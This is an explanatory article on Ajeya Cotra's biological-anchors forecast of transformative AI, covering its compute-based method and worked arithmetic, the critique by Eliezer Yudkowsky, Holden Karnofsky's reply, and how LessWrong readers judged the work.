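# How the biological-anchors AI timelines report and its critics have been judged since 2020

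## The report, the critique and the forum where they were judged

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or influence. On 18 September 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, posted one of the most discussed, *Draft report on AI timelines*. She used biological quantities, such as the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood, to estimate how much computation it might take to train an AI system that could transform the world economy. She then estimated when somebody could afford that much computation, and her central date was about 2050. Each biological quantity is an "anchor" for the estimate, so the report is usually called the biological-anchors report, or Bio Anchors.

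Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, published the best-known attack on the report, *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, on 1 December 2021. He argued that estimates of this type tell us very little about when advanced AI will arrive. He also thought Cotra's date was too late. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder and longtime chief executive of Open Philanthropy, responded on 23 December 2021 with *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. He thought most of the criticism was aimed at assumptions Cotra had explicitly declined to make, and that the value of her method was in setting rough limits on when such AI could arrive.

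Yudkowsky wrote his essay as a dialogue with imagined opponents, including one called "OpenPhil" whose lines he invented. At one point he leaves an answer blank because he cannot predict it. Karnofsky thought the dialogue could easily give readers a wrong picture of the report, and he filled about half of his reply with quotations to avoid misrepresenting Yudkowsky in turn.

### Why a foundation wanted a date

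Open Philanthropy was part of effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and argument to try to work out where money and effort do the most good. The Berkman Klein Center's profile *Holden Karnofsky* ranks the foundation among the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and biosecurity since 2015. In *Biological Anchors*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) put its wealth at $20 billion and guessed that this was most of the money in AI safety.

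How a donor of that size should spend its money depends partly on when transformative AI will arrive. If it is ten years away, there is a case for spending quickly and on people who already know the field. If it is fifty years away, the donor can pay for doctorates and new institutes, or keep most of the money until people understand the problem better. Karnofsky wrote four posts summarising hundreds of pages of technical reports, including Cotra's. Nearly all of them, Karnofsky wrote in *Forecasting transformative AI*, were about forecasting "one number", the year by which transformative AI will exist. Alexander found it a little comic that Open Philanthropy called Cotra's 169-page report "informal" when it was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants.

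### Cotra's cautions

Cotra released the report with several warnings. She had worked mostly on the structure of the argument so far, and she described the numbers as "very much in flux". She had written most of the text before July 2020 and had not yet incorporated all the comments she had received since. The report might well contain errors. Its conclusions did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view, so she asked readers not to share it in a "low-bandwidth way", such as by posting its key graphics on Facebook or Twitter. A copy of the post, with the same warnings, appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2020.

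She wanted feedback, so she put the text in a shared folder with a model written in Python. The research organisation Ought connected the model to its forecasting platform, Elicit, so that readers could see which values other people would choose for the inputs. The 2050 estimate came from her own settings, and anyone who disagreed with them could change them.

In June 2022 the research group Epoch AI published a visual summary of Cotra's report, *Grokking Bioanchors*, because the report ran to more than 200 pages with its appendices and probably few people had read all of it. The summary's writer had heard anecdotally that people were already using the results in AI governance work, and thought it likely that the report had strongly influenced many safety researchers. By then Karnofsky had called the method the biggest input into his own thinking about timelines, apart from what he took on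 trust from other people, though his median of about 2060 differed from Cotra's.

Her warnings deserve some weight in judging the work. It is unfair to treat a provisional input as a considered commitment, and quoting "2050" without the spread around it is close to what she had asked people not to do. But the warnings excuse less as time passes. Once a major funder relies on a method and researchers plan around its output, it is reasonable to ask whether the output was any good, however the report was labelled.

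### What the date was a date for

Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in 2016, and Cotra adapted it. In her report it means software with "at least as profound an impact" on the world's course as the Industrial Revolution had. She quantified that impact as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, since the world economy grew by roughly 0.1 per cent a year before 1700 and roughly 1 per cent after 1850. A second tenfold acceleration, from today's 2 to 3 per cent, would mean growth of 20 to 30 per cent a year, and the world economy would double in less than four years instead of 23 to 35. Software meets Cotra's definition if it could produce such growth when used everywhere it would be profitable, even if people are slow to adopt it.

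Others use the term more loosely. Karnofsky has described it as AI powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future". The *ETAI White Paper* (2024), from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, says he has compared it to the agricultural as well as the industrial revolution, and notes that people still dispute how the idea relates to human-level AI and artificial general intelligence.

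Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, but most writers use the term for a system that can do nearly any intellectual task about as well as a person. Cotra defines transformative AI by its economic effect, so either could arrive without the other. A general system might exist for years while energy supply, regulation or the pace of building factories holds growth far below 20 per cent. Many narrower systems might also transform the economy together, even if none of them is general. According to Alexander, Cotra thought such a spread of interacting technologies might well be more likely than one giant model. Someone can therefore consistently expect AGI in 2035 and transformative AI in 2050.

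People in the debate have often treated transformative AI and AGI as the same thing. In Yudkowsky's essay, an imaginary "OpenPhil" announces an estimate of the computation needed for AGI. Alexander wrote in 2022 that Open Philanthropy had asked when "human-level AI" would arrive, though he also gave Cotra's term. In his later retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, he called her headline prediction "an AGI timeline centered around the 2050s". Part of the gap between her 2050 and someone else's AGI date in the 2030s may therefore exist because they are forecasting different things.

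Economic growth probably plays a smaller part in the forecast than the wording of the definition suggests, though how large a part is hard to say. The anchors concern the computation behind brains and evolution, and none of them refers to growth. In a footnote to its summary, Epoch AI suspects that Cotra would have used the same anchors under a somewhat different definition. In a passage that Karnofsky quotes, Cotra wrote that her model estimates when some project could obtain enough computation to train a transformative model with contemporary methods, assuming that existing trends continue. Marius Hobbhahn also stressed, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, that the result is the year in which such a model could be trained. He guessed that zero to four more years might pass before it had been built and had changed the economy. Cotra's definition therefore gives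 more support than her calculation does to the defence that the forecast was about explosive growth and that AGI in the 2030s would not contradict it.

The 2050 figure is a median, the year by which Cotra thought transformative AI was as likely as not to have arrived. It is not necessarily the most likely year, and it does not show how widely the probability is spread. According to Epoch AI, the model's probability of transformative AI was about 8 per cent before 2030, 47 per cent before 2050 and 78 per cent before 2100. The exact median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting more precision than she had.

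Cotra counted computation in FLOP. One FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and a model's training cost is the total number of these operations. FLOP per second measures a machine's speed. According to Epoch AI, Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would take a supercomputer performing 10¹⁷ FLOP per second nine and a half months. Because the quantities are so large and uncertain, the report and its critics discuss them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. One order of magnitude can correspond to a modest number of years. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, so a tenfold fall would take a little over eight years.

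### LessWrong and its ways of scoring

All three texts appeared on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, where most of the early judgement of them took place. Yudkowsky, a party to the dispute, founded the site, and Alexander teasingly describes it as a place for Yudkowsky's fans to discuss Yudkowsky's ideas. The texts also appeared on the Alignment Forum, a smaller sister site for technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend. Only approved members can post there directly, and their posts also appear on LessWrong. Readers' scores have some value, since plenty of LessWrong users disagree with Yudkowsky, but they don't represent the views of AI researchers at large.

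Readers score posts with karma by voting them up or down. Votes from readers with high karma count for more, so a post's total doesn't show how many people voted for it. The total also depends on how many people saw the post, which favours well-known writers and heated arguments. Separately, the site's moderators "curate" a few posts by featuring them and sending them to subscribers. A moderator curates a post because they think it is worth reading, and may still doubt its conclusion.

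In the annual Review, users also go back to posts that are at least a year old, nominate the ones they value, write reviews and vote again. *2020 Review*, the organisers' instructions for the final vote on posts from 2020, lists two purposes: to improve the community's long-term feedback to writers, and to establish common knowledge of the best ideas on the site. Anyone who had registered before 2020 could take part, but the organisers would give more weight to users with at least 1,000 karma when they later assembled books or collections.

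A voter gave a post 1 for "good", 4 for "quite important" or 9 for "extremely important", with matching negative scores for posts that were misleading, harmful or unimportant. Each voter had 500 points, and a vote of strength *n* used (*n*² + *n*)/2 points, so a 1 used 1 point, a 4 used 10 and a 9 used 45. Eleven top votes used nearly all the points. Voters who overspent had all their votes scaled down in proportion. The system is meant to make strong opinions use up many points, but one commenter pointed out a weakness, which was that a voter could give −1 to almost all of the 122 eligible posts for about 122 points and still have some 378 left for favourites.

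The organisers published the results of the 2020 Review on 2 February 2022, two months after Yudkowsky's essay and six weeks after Karnofsky's reply. Readers who voted on Cotra's report in the final round could already have read Yudkowsky's essay, the strongest attack on the report. The essay was posted in December 2021, so it was not eligible until the following year's Review.

### Date, method and esteem

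People who say that Cotra or Yudkowsky "was right" may be talking about the date, the method or how readers regarded the work. Evidence about one is often weak evidence about the others.

Nobody can yet score the date directly, because 2050 has not come, but observers can compare the probabilities that forecasters assigned. If transformative AI in Cotra's sense arrived before 2030, a forecaster who had given that event a 50 per cent chance would have done about six times better than her model, which gave it about 8 per cent. That would count against her forecast without refuting it, since events with a probability of 8 per cent do happen. Without such an event, the evidence on the date is indirect and comes largely from forecasters changing their minds and from trends running faster or slower than she assumed.

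A forecast's method and its date need separate judgments, because a poor method can hit the right year by luck and a sensible one can miss because of a single wrong input. Yudkowsky tells his imagined version of Hans Moravec, a roboticist who in 1988 predicted strong AI for about 2010, that a completely broken justification for a date does not show that the date is wrong. He applies the same rule to Cotra, arguing that we could learn very little about arrival times from her method and, "separately", that her dates are too late on his own model. Early arrival of powerful AI would therefore support his claim about her dates but would not settle his claim about her method. In his retrospective, Alexander says that the report's assumptions mostly held up against its challengers but that its headline date no longer looks plausible.

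Readers could also admire the report without accepting its estimates. One commenter under Cotra's post called it the best thing ever written about AI timelines, but said its estimate of the required computation should be substantially lower, which would make the forecast date earlier. That reader could honestly have given the report a 9 for importance on the Review's scale while rejecting its central number.

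## How the report turns biology into a date

For each year, Cotra's model compares the computation needed to train a transformative model with the amount the best-funded project could afford for a single training run. In 2020 the affordable amount was far too small, but it was growing, and better methods were reducing the amount needed. The forecast date is the year the affordable amount reaches the amount needed.

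Four inputs determine that year. R is the computation that training would take with the knowledge of 2020. A is the factor by which better algorithms have reduced that requirement since 2020. C is the number of FLOP that a dollar buys, and S is the number of dollars that somebody will spend on the final training run. Transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year *t* in which

S(*t*) × C(*t*) ≥ R ÷ A(*t*).

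Only R relates to biology, and the other three inputs are trends that Cotra projected forward. R is also the hardest to estimate. According to *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*, her distribution for R spans more than 20 orders of magnitude, and she spent most of her time on it.

### From a brain to a training cost

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses six anchors to estimate R. Three treat the transformative model as an ordinary neural network on roughly the scale of a human brain, and differ only in horizon length. Cotra assigns these three a combined 65 per cent of her probability.

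A neural network performs simple arithmetic with a very large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training means running the network on one example after another and adjusting the parameters a little each time. The total cost is therefore the cost of running the network for a moment, multiplied by the number of moments it needs. Cotra wrote this as

training FLOP = F × H × K*P*^α.

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to take in as much material as a person does in one second. For text, that is three or four words. Cotra's central estimate for the human brain was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. She multiplied this by ten to allow for the state of network design in 2020, which gave 10¹⁶ for F.

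Cotra derived *P*, the number of parameters, from *F*. Typical networks perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter for each input they process. She thought a model would need to process between 0.1 and 10 inputs per second to work at human speed. She supported this range with three comparisons: a synapse fires roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and human reaction times are around a quarter of a second. The two ranges together imply between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra centred her distribution on 3 × 10¹⁴, slightly below the number of synapses in a human brain.

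The last factor, K*P*^α, is the number of data points the model needs. Larger networks need more data, and Cotra based her estimate of how much more on a mixture of theory and experiments with existing models. Her central values were about 1,700 for K and 0.8 for α, so a network with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data. A network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters would need about 6.5 × 10¹⁴ data points.

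H is the horizon length, the subjective time that each data point takes up. For a one-year horizon (about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds), multiplying the central values gives 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, compared with Cotra's reported median of 10³⁸. The match is worse for shorter horizons, with 2 × 10³⁵ against her 3 × 10³⁴ at 8.8 hours, and 2 × 10³² against her 10³¹ at 32 seconds. Her medians came from whole probability distributions, so this hand calculation shows how the formula works but does not reproduce her results.

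The brain estimate determines both how much computation each second of data takes and how many parameters the model has, which determines how much data it needs. If the true figure were ten times higher, training would require about 60 times as much computation.

### How long before feedback

A next-word prediction can be scored immediately, so the horizon length, H, for that task is around a second. A model that writes novels might work for subjective years before anybody could judge the result. Raising H from one second to 32 years multiplies the training compute by a billion, and Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty.

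She thought short-horizon models could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5 per cent of economically valuable labour. Customer service was one of her examples, because calls are brief and a good reply usually depends on what the customer has just said. She was less sure that such models could transform the economy.

Cotra's argument for long horizons started from how much practice machines needed. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft, practised for 400,000 subjective years, while human professionals train for a few. Cotra expected that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, and she doubted that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand. They would probably have to train a model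 to learn well, which researchers call meta-learning. Evolution had plausibly done this to animals, over generations that lasted months or years. By analogy, telling which of two models learned better might take months or years of subjective time.

To illustrate the cost, Cotra considered a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person. She gave it a horizon of one hour, 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10⁹ parameters, which put it between a bee and a mouse in scale. Training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million at 2020 prices. (Her printed equation has 10¹¹ parameters, which would cost about $4 billion, but her total matches 3 × 10⁹.) Nobody had built such a model, which Cotra found unsurprising given the price. Her explanation is reasonable, but it also means that nobody could use the poor results of meta-learning by 2020 to judge whether her framework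 was correct.

She also listed ways researchers might shorten the horizon. They could reward a model immediately for steps that tend to help later, much as adults praise children for doing homework. A model could learn short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Some long-range skills might be simple enough to need few examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota reached a high standard with a horizon of about two minutes, though a match lasts about 20, largely because its fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. Cotra expected such methods to be more practical in 2030 or 2040 than in 2020. She wrote that a more accurate forecasting model would have raised the probability of short horizons over time, but hers kept it fixed.

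Real tasks mix skills with different horizons, and the average horizon depends heavily on how much weight each skill gets. In one of Cotra's illustrations, a fixed fraction of the training data goes to the shortest horizon, the same fraction of the remainder goes to the next, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is 15 minutes if the fraction is 0.8 and 4.4 years if it is 0.2. She had no strong evidence for either fraction. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* later tentatively concluded that horizon length is too hard to measure to be useful in practice for estimating training requirements.

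Cotra responded to the uncertainty by dividing the range into three parts. Short horizons run from 1 second to about 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds. Medium horizons run from there to about 12 days, with a median of 8.8 hours. Long horizons extend to 32 years, with a median of one year. (She printed 8.8 hours as the lower end of the long range, but its median and her statement that all three ranges are equally wide require about 12 days.)

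### A lifetime, a genome and all of evolution

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds, about 32 years, performs 10²⁴ FLOP in total. Cotra thought machines would need more, because existing models already trained on far more data than a person sees and because babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and physical objects. She also drew on the AI researcher Paul Christiano's finding that artefacts tend to cost 1,000 to 100,000 times more to manufacture than their natural counterparts. She raised the median, "somewhat arbitrarily" in her words, by a factor of 1,000, to 10²⁷ FLOP.

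She then adjusted it again. AlphaStar had used about 10²³ FLOP, at a cost of around $1 million. If that much computation, or a few hundred times more, could produce transformative AI, some rich company would probably have produced it already. Cotra therefore ruled out requirements below 10²³ and reduced the probability of those between 10²³ and 10²⁷, with smaller reductions towards the top of the range. This removed about 10 per cent of the short-horizon anchor's probability and about 30 per cent of the lifetime anchor's, raising the lifetime anchor's median to 10²⁸. The other anchors hardly changed. The argument depends on companies recognising the opportunity and acting on it. Cotra acknowledged that markets are not always efficient, which is presumably why she made the higher requirements less likely without ruling them out.

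For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain-sized computation of 10¹⁶ FLOP per second but based the parameter count on the information in the human genome, 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes. The rationale is that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and perhaps researchers could do something similar. The anchor assumes a long horizon, between 1 and 32 years, and its median requirement is 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra doubted that anybody could soon design a network with so few parameters for the computation it performs. If it were possible, she argued, a model that learned video games quickly should have cost only two or three million dollars, and nobody had made one. She found the anchor more plausible as a rough guide to how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

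The evolution anchor is the total computation performed by the nervous systems of all animals since the first neurons. Cotra put the period at about 10¹⁶ seconds. She took the typical ancestor to be a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second, and assumed a population of 10²¹. That makes 10²⁵ FLOP per second across the population, and 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period. She saw obvious ways to do better than evolution, such as smaller populations and clearer tests of ability, but did not lower the figure, partly because she might have undercounted the computation elsewhere.

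### The weights

Cotra gave each anchor a probability of being roughly right about the computation required. Working largely from the top down, she thought there was a 90 per cent chance that the amount implied by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80 per cent chance for the long-horizon network's amount or less. Within that 80 per cent she favoured medium horizons, because horizons of hours or days seemed to allow much more valuable work than horizons of seconds or minutes, and because methods for shortening horizons might plausibly bring months down to hours. She said that this division relied more on intuition than her estimate for the evolution anchor did, and that other people might reasonably divide it differently.

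| Anchor | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight | Requirement halves every | Maximum gain from algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 100 times |
| Network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 20% | 3 years | 100 times |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 1,000 times |
| Network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 1,000 times |
| Network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 15% | 2 years | 10,000 times |
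| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 100,000 times |
| More than any anchor | none | 10% | none | none |

The last row covers the possibility that even the total computation done by evolution would be too little. Cotra assumed that transformative AI would then not arrive before 2100, so her model's probability of it arriving this century cannot exceed 90 per cent.

Some later summaries differ from these figures. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander counts five anchors, where Cotra had six, and puts the evolution anchor at 10⁴⁵ FLOP, which is 10,000 times her figure. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives short horizons a weight of 15 per cent and long ones 20 per cent, which reverses Cotra's numbers.

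### Algorithmic progress

The requirement falls as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Cotra assumed a different rate for each anchor and capped the total gain, as the last two columns of the table show. For the medium-horizon network, the requirement halves every two years and eventually falls from 3 × 10³⁴ to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP.

She wrote that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on this input than on any of the other three. Her main source was *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They took six leading open-source image classifiers from 2012 to 2019 and trained each until it matched the 2012 network AlexNet on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. EfficientNet-B0, the 2019 model, needed about 44 times less computation than AlexNet had, so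 the requirement halved about every 16 months over those seven years.

Hernandez and Brown also looked at commercial software for a type of optimisation problem. With the hardware held constant, solving times halved about every 13 months between 1996 and 2017. Cotra knew of one other systematic study, published in 2013 and mostly about problems outside machine learning. She relied on Christiano's impression that its results implied halving times of 13 to 36 months, and did not examine the study in detail.

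Cotra then chose slower rates than most of this evidence suggested, for two reasons. First, image classification has a clear benchmark, and many researchers were trying directly to improve their scores on it. They could not do the same for transformative AI, because no such system existed to measure. Second, transformative AI might require progress on several problems at once, such as vision, language and movement, before the total computation required fell by half. Both reasons are sensible, but neither determines how large the adjustment should be. Cotra admitted "massive room for judgment" and expected many readers to change her numbers, some of them in the opposite direction. Alexander later identified this input as the report's largest error.

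### Prices and spending

Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP at 2020 prices, which she considered optimistic even for a well-run project. Hadshar describes how Cotra projected this forward in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. Cotra chose a halving time of 2.5 years for prices after weighing slower recent progress against an older, faster trend that had continued through several changes of hardware. She also expected a one-off gain from chips designed for AI, and later gains from technologies such as optical computing. She considered the price forecast the least robust set of numbers in the report, especially after 2040, though she had researched at least one other input less.

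Her spending forecast starts with a $1 billion training run in 2025. She estimated how much companies would eventually pay for a project that might produce transformative AI, and what share of that would go to the final training run. Working backwards from those estimates, she forecast that spending would double every two years until 2040. Growth then slows until spending reaches a ceiling of 1 per cent of the largest national economy's output, after which it rises with that economy at 3 per cent a year.

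### One date by hand

The medium-horizon network is the anchor with the most weight, so it makes a good example. Its median requirement is 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP.

By 2040, spending will have doubled seven and a half times, from $1 billion to about $181 billion. The computation a dollar buys will have doubled eight times, to 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. A project could therefore afford about 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Over the same 20 years the requirement will have halved ten times, to about 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is still about 6.5 times what the project could afford.

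Algorithms have now reached their thousandfold limit, so only higher spending and falling compute prices can close the remaining gap, a factor of 6.5. If spending keeps doubling every two years, the two together provide 0.9 doublings a year. Closing the gap takes 2.7 doublings, or three years, which gives a date of 2043 if spending has no ceiling. The final run would cost about $512 billion.

With the ceiling, the project cannot spend that much. If US output was about $21 trillion in 2020 and grows by 3 per cent a year, 1 per cent of it will be about $410 billion in 2043. If spending doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling, the crossing moves only to late 2043. If spending stops doubling in 2040 and then grows with the economy, the crossing moves to 2046. Cotra's gradual slowdown lies between these two cases, so the ceiling adds one to three years for this anchor.

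The spending ceiling makes much more difference when the training requirement is larger. The long-horizon network needs 10³⁸ FLOP, or 10³⁴ after the maximum algorithmic gain. Without a ceiling, it becomes affordable in 2052, when a single training run would cost nearly $13 trillion. With the ceiling, the date is about 2063.

The next table uses the medium-horizon network again and varies only the algorithmic halving time. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches the ceiling. The middle column keeps Cotra's thousandfold limit on algorithmic gains, and the right-hand column removes it.

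| Requirement halves every | Date with the limit | Date without the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2043 | 2036 |
| 16 months | 2043 | 2038 |
| 2 years (Cotra) | 2043 | 2041 |
| 3 years | 2046 | 2046 |
| 4 years | 2049 | 2049 |

Slower progress delays the date by several years. Faster progress doesn't change the date while the limit is in place, because algorithms reach the full thousandfold gain by 2040 even at Cotra's rate, and reaching it sooner doesn't help a project that still lacks the money. Without the limit, shortening the halving time from two years to one brings the date forward by almost six years, and using the rate that Hernandez and Brown measured brings it forward by about three.

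This arithmetic assumes that progress stops suddenly at the limit. Cotra had the requirement approach its lowest value by 2100, and on a more gradual curve the halving time would have some effect even with the limit in place. Even so, correcting her algorithmic input requires reconsidering both the halving time and the limit. The evidence she cited concerned the speed of progress and gave her little help in estimating the limit.

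### From one date to a distribution

Cotra's model does the same calculation for the whole range of possible requirements. For each year, it takes the amount of computation a project could afford and adds up the probabilities of all requirements at or below that amount, after allowing for algorithmic progress. The total is the probability that transformative AI is affordable by then. Alexander reported in *Biological Anchors* that her preferred settings give a median of 2052, with a probability of about 10 per cent by 2031 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

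Nearly all of this spread comes from R, because Cotra gave the training requirement a wide probability distribution but entered prices, spending and algorithmic progress as single projected paths. She published an aggressive and a conservative forecast alongside her best guess, but the 10 per cent for 2031 does not allow for the chance that her best-guess growth rates were too low.

The low probability of early arrival follows mostly from the weights given to the anchors. On her inputs, a project in 2031 could afford about 1.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, which is well above the lifetime anchor's median. The short-horizon network's median is still nearly 50 times larger than that, even after 11 years of algorithmic progress. The 10 per cent probability for 2031 therefore comes mainly from part of the lifetime anchor's 5 per cent weight and the lower end of the short-horizon anchor's range. To get a much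 higher figure, a reader would have to give more weight to the anchors that require less computation or assume that computation grows faster.

The median depends less on the choice of anchors. Alexander found that keeping only the brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the model's estimates, because the anchors that require less compute and those that require more roughly cancel out. The hand calculation gives a somewhat earlier date than 2052 for that anchor, but it leaves out the 10 per cent chance that no anchor is sufficient.

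Changes to the growth inputs can move the median by decades. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks that included questions about the price of computation, spending on training runs and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar took the median answers of the superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, and put them into Cotra's model without changing her training requirements. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, but they expected computation prices to halve only every 4.1 years and spending to double only every 8.4 years. These inputs moved the model's median from about 2050 to about 2090.

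## Yudkowsky's argument and Karnofsky's reply

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky accepts that computing power keeps getting cheaper and that somebody will eventually have enough of it to build AGI. But he denies that anybody can work out how much is enough, and therefore when AGI will be built. His argument is spread over a long dialogue with scenes set between 1988 and 2020, and can be summarized in six steps.

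1. Somebody can build AGI once the computing power available reaches the computing power required.
2. The date therefore depends on how fast available computing power grows, how fast knowledge about minds and algorithms grows, and the function that gives the computing power required at each level of knowledge.
3. People can graph available computing power. They have no good graph of knowledge, and they know almost nothing about the function.
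4. Ignorance of any one of these is enough to ruin a forecast.
5. A biological quantity doesn't fix the function, because brains, evolution and AI systems use computation in very different ways.
6. A forecast that rests on a biological quantity therefore gives very little information about the date.

Write H(*t*) for the computing power somebody can obtain in year *t*, K(*t*) for what researchers know by then, and *f* for the function. AGI becomes possible in the first year in which

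H(*t*) ≥ *f*(K(*t*)).

Cotra's inequality has the same form. Her trends in spending and prices make up H(*t*), and her R ÷ A(*t*) is an estimate of *f*(K(*t*)). She and Yudkowsky agree about this structure but disagree about whether anyone can use biology to estimate the right-hand side.

Yudkowsky uses a joke law to illustrate the difficulty: the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If the smartest people alive have an IQ of 190 and destroying the world currently takes 200, the danger begins in 15 years. But the 200 is made up, so the 15-year estimate is worthless even if the law is exactly true. Deriving the 200 in five different ways, with wide error bars on each, wouldn't improve the estimate.

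The step about ignorance is too strong as he states it. A forecaster can know something about a quantity without knowing it exactly, and exponential growth limits how far a large error moves the forecast date. With Cotra's inputs for the medium-horizon network, cheaper computation, higher spending and better algorithms together cover a little over six orders of magnitude between 2025 and 2040. A thousandfold error in the requirement would therefore move the date by only about seven years during that period. The imaginary Moravec argues similarly that even three orders of magnitude are just ten years of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the power of computer chips. Yudkowsky answers that Moravec has measured the wrong thing. If so, there is no reason to expect the error to stay within three orders of magnitude, or any other limit. The argument therefore depends on the claim that biology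 doesn't fix the function.

His main support for that claim is an analogy with electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI should also need 20 watts, or that it should have arrived once engineers could supply a computer with that much power. We know that neurons pump ions and transistors switch currents, so we can see that they use energy too differently for the brain's wattage to be a useful guide. Yudkowsky thinks comparing brains and AGI by computation is just as unhelpful, and only looks more reasonable because we don't know how a brain uses its computation or how the first AGI will.

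He also notes that a typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain has to do in parallel much of what a chip can do in sequence. A fast sequential machine can imitate a parallel one more efficiently than the reverse. By his figures, the brain's computation is also about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He is confident that a skilled enough designer could build a human-level mind that uses fewer operations per second than a brain usefully performs, though neither point shows when anyone will have that skill. The point about speed is relevant to his claim, but the thermodynamic figure is weaker evidence because it concerns the energy each operation uses, not the number of operations a mind needs.

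Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on watts if AI performance improved steadily with power use, insect-like abilities appeared at roughly insect-like power, and there were no better measure to use. He thinks the evidence does look like that for computation, and that extra power is useful mainly because it allows extra computation. This is a good answer to the charge that Cotra's reasoning would justify a forecast from watts equally well, but a weaker reason to expect human-level ability at anything like Cotra's amounts of computation. Performance could rise steadily with computation and still reach the human level at a million times her estimate or a millionth of it.

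### The forecasts before Cotra's

Yudkowsky's most detailed example is Moravec's forecast. Moravec estimated the brain's computing power at 10¹³ operations a second, based on the retina, the part whose computations scientists understood in most detail. He projected that supercomputers would reach that speed by about 2010 and expected strong AI at around the same time. Yudkowsky says supercomputers reached it in 2008. Moravec was therefore close on hardware, the one input he could graph, but his forecast of strong AI still failed, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument.

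Cotra and Yudkowsky explain differently why forecasts like Moravec's failed. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, Cotra said that forecasters in this tradition had predicted when a computer as powerful as a brain would be cheap, and had underestimated how hard it would be to find the program to run on it. Her report adds the computation needed for that search. Yudkowsky doubts that adding one missing factor repairs the method. When Moravec was writing, programmers could write a chess program and run it without training it first, and nobody could train a neural network more than a few layers deep. Yudkowsky argues that Moravec could not have known that researchers would later use millions of times as much computation to train a system as to run it.

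Even the idea that more computation produces better results is fairly recent. Yudkowsky recalls the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how viewers would rate films. The winning entry in 2007 averaged 107 models from about half a dozen families. A modern researcher might train one larger model instead, but in 2007 there was no standard way to turn much more computing power into much better predictions. The need for the computation that Moravec left out became obvious only after the field had changed, and Yudkowsky expects the field to change again.

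The inventor Ray Kurzweil calculated in 2001 that a $1,000 computer would match the human brain in 2023, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. He extended the same trend to 2059, when one cent would buy ten billion times that much computing power. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky argued to him that once AIs can think as well as people, they can do research on chips, so the trend should not continue unchanged for another three decades. This is a reasonable objection to Kurzweil's forecast for the years after 2023, but it does little to show that he derived the 2023 date badly.

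In about 2006, someone on the internet, whom Yudkowsky does not name, added up the computation performed by all the brains that evolved before modern humans. The total was around 10⁴³ operations (Yudkowsky has forgotten the exact figure), and the person concluded that AGI was a long way off. Yudkowsky says he dismissed the number at once as absurdly high. He argues that the approach appeals mainly to people who have no idea how to design a mind, and that researchers were bound to learn something before they had enough computing power to re-run evolution. The estimate was therefore, in his view, much more likely to be too high than too low. Researchers later came to rely on gradient descent, which adjusts a network's parameters a little after each example, and Yudkowsky estimates that this lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude.

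Karnofsky thought it perfectly reasonable to reject 10⁴³ as a median, but he found it hard to see how the figure could be irrelevant, since people can presumably use computation at least as intelligently as evolution did. He also suspected that whoever proposed the figure had meant it as something closer to an upper limit. Cotra's report uses the evolution anchor in roughly that way, and she thought it 90 per cent likely to be enough.

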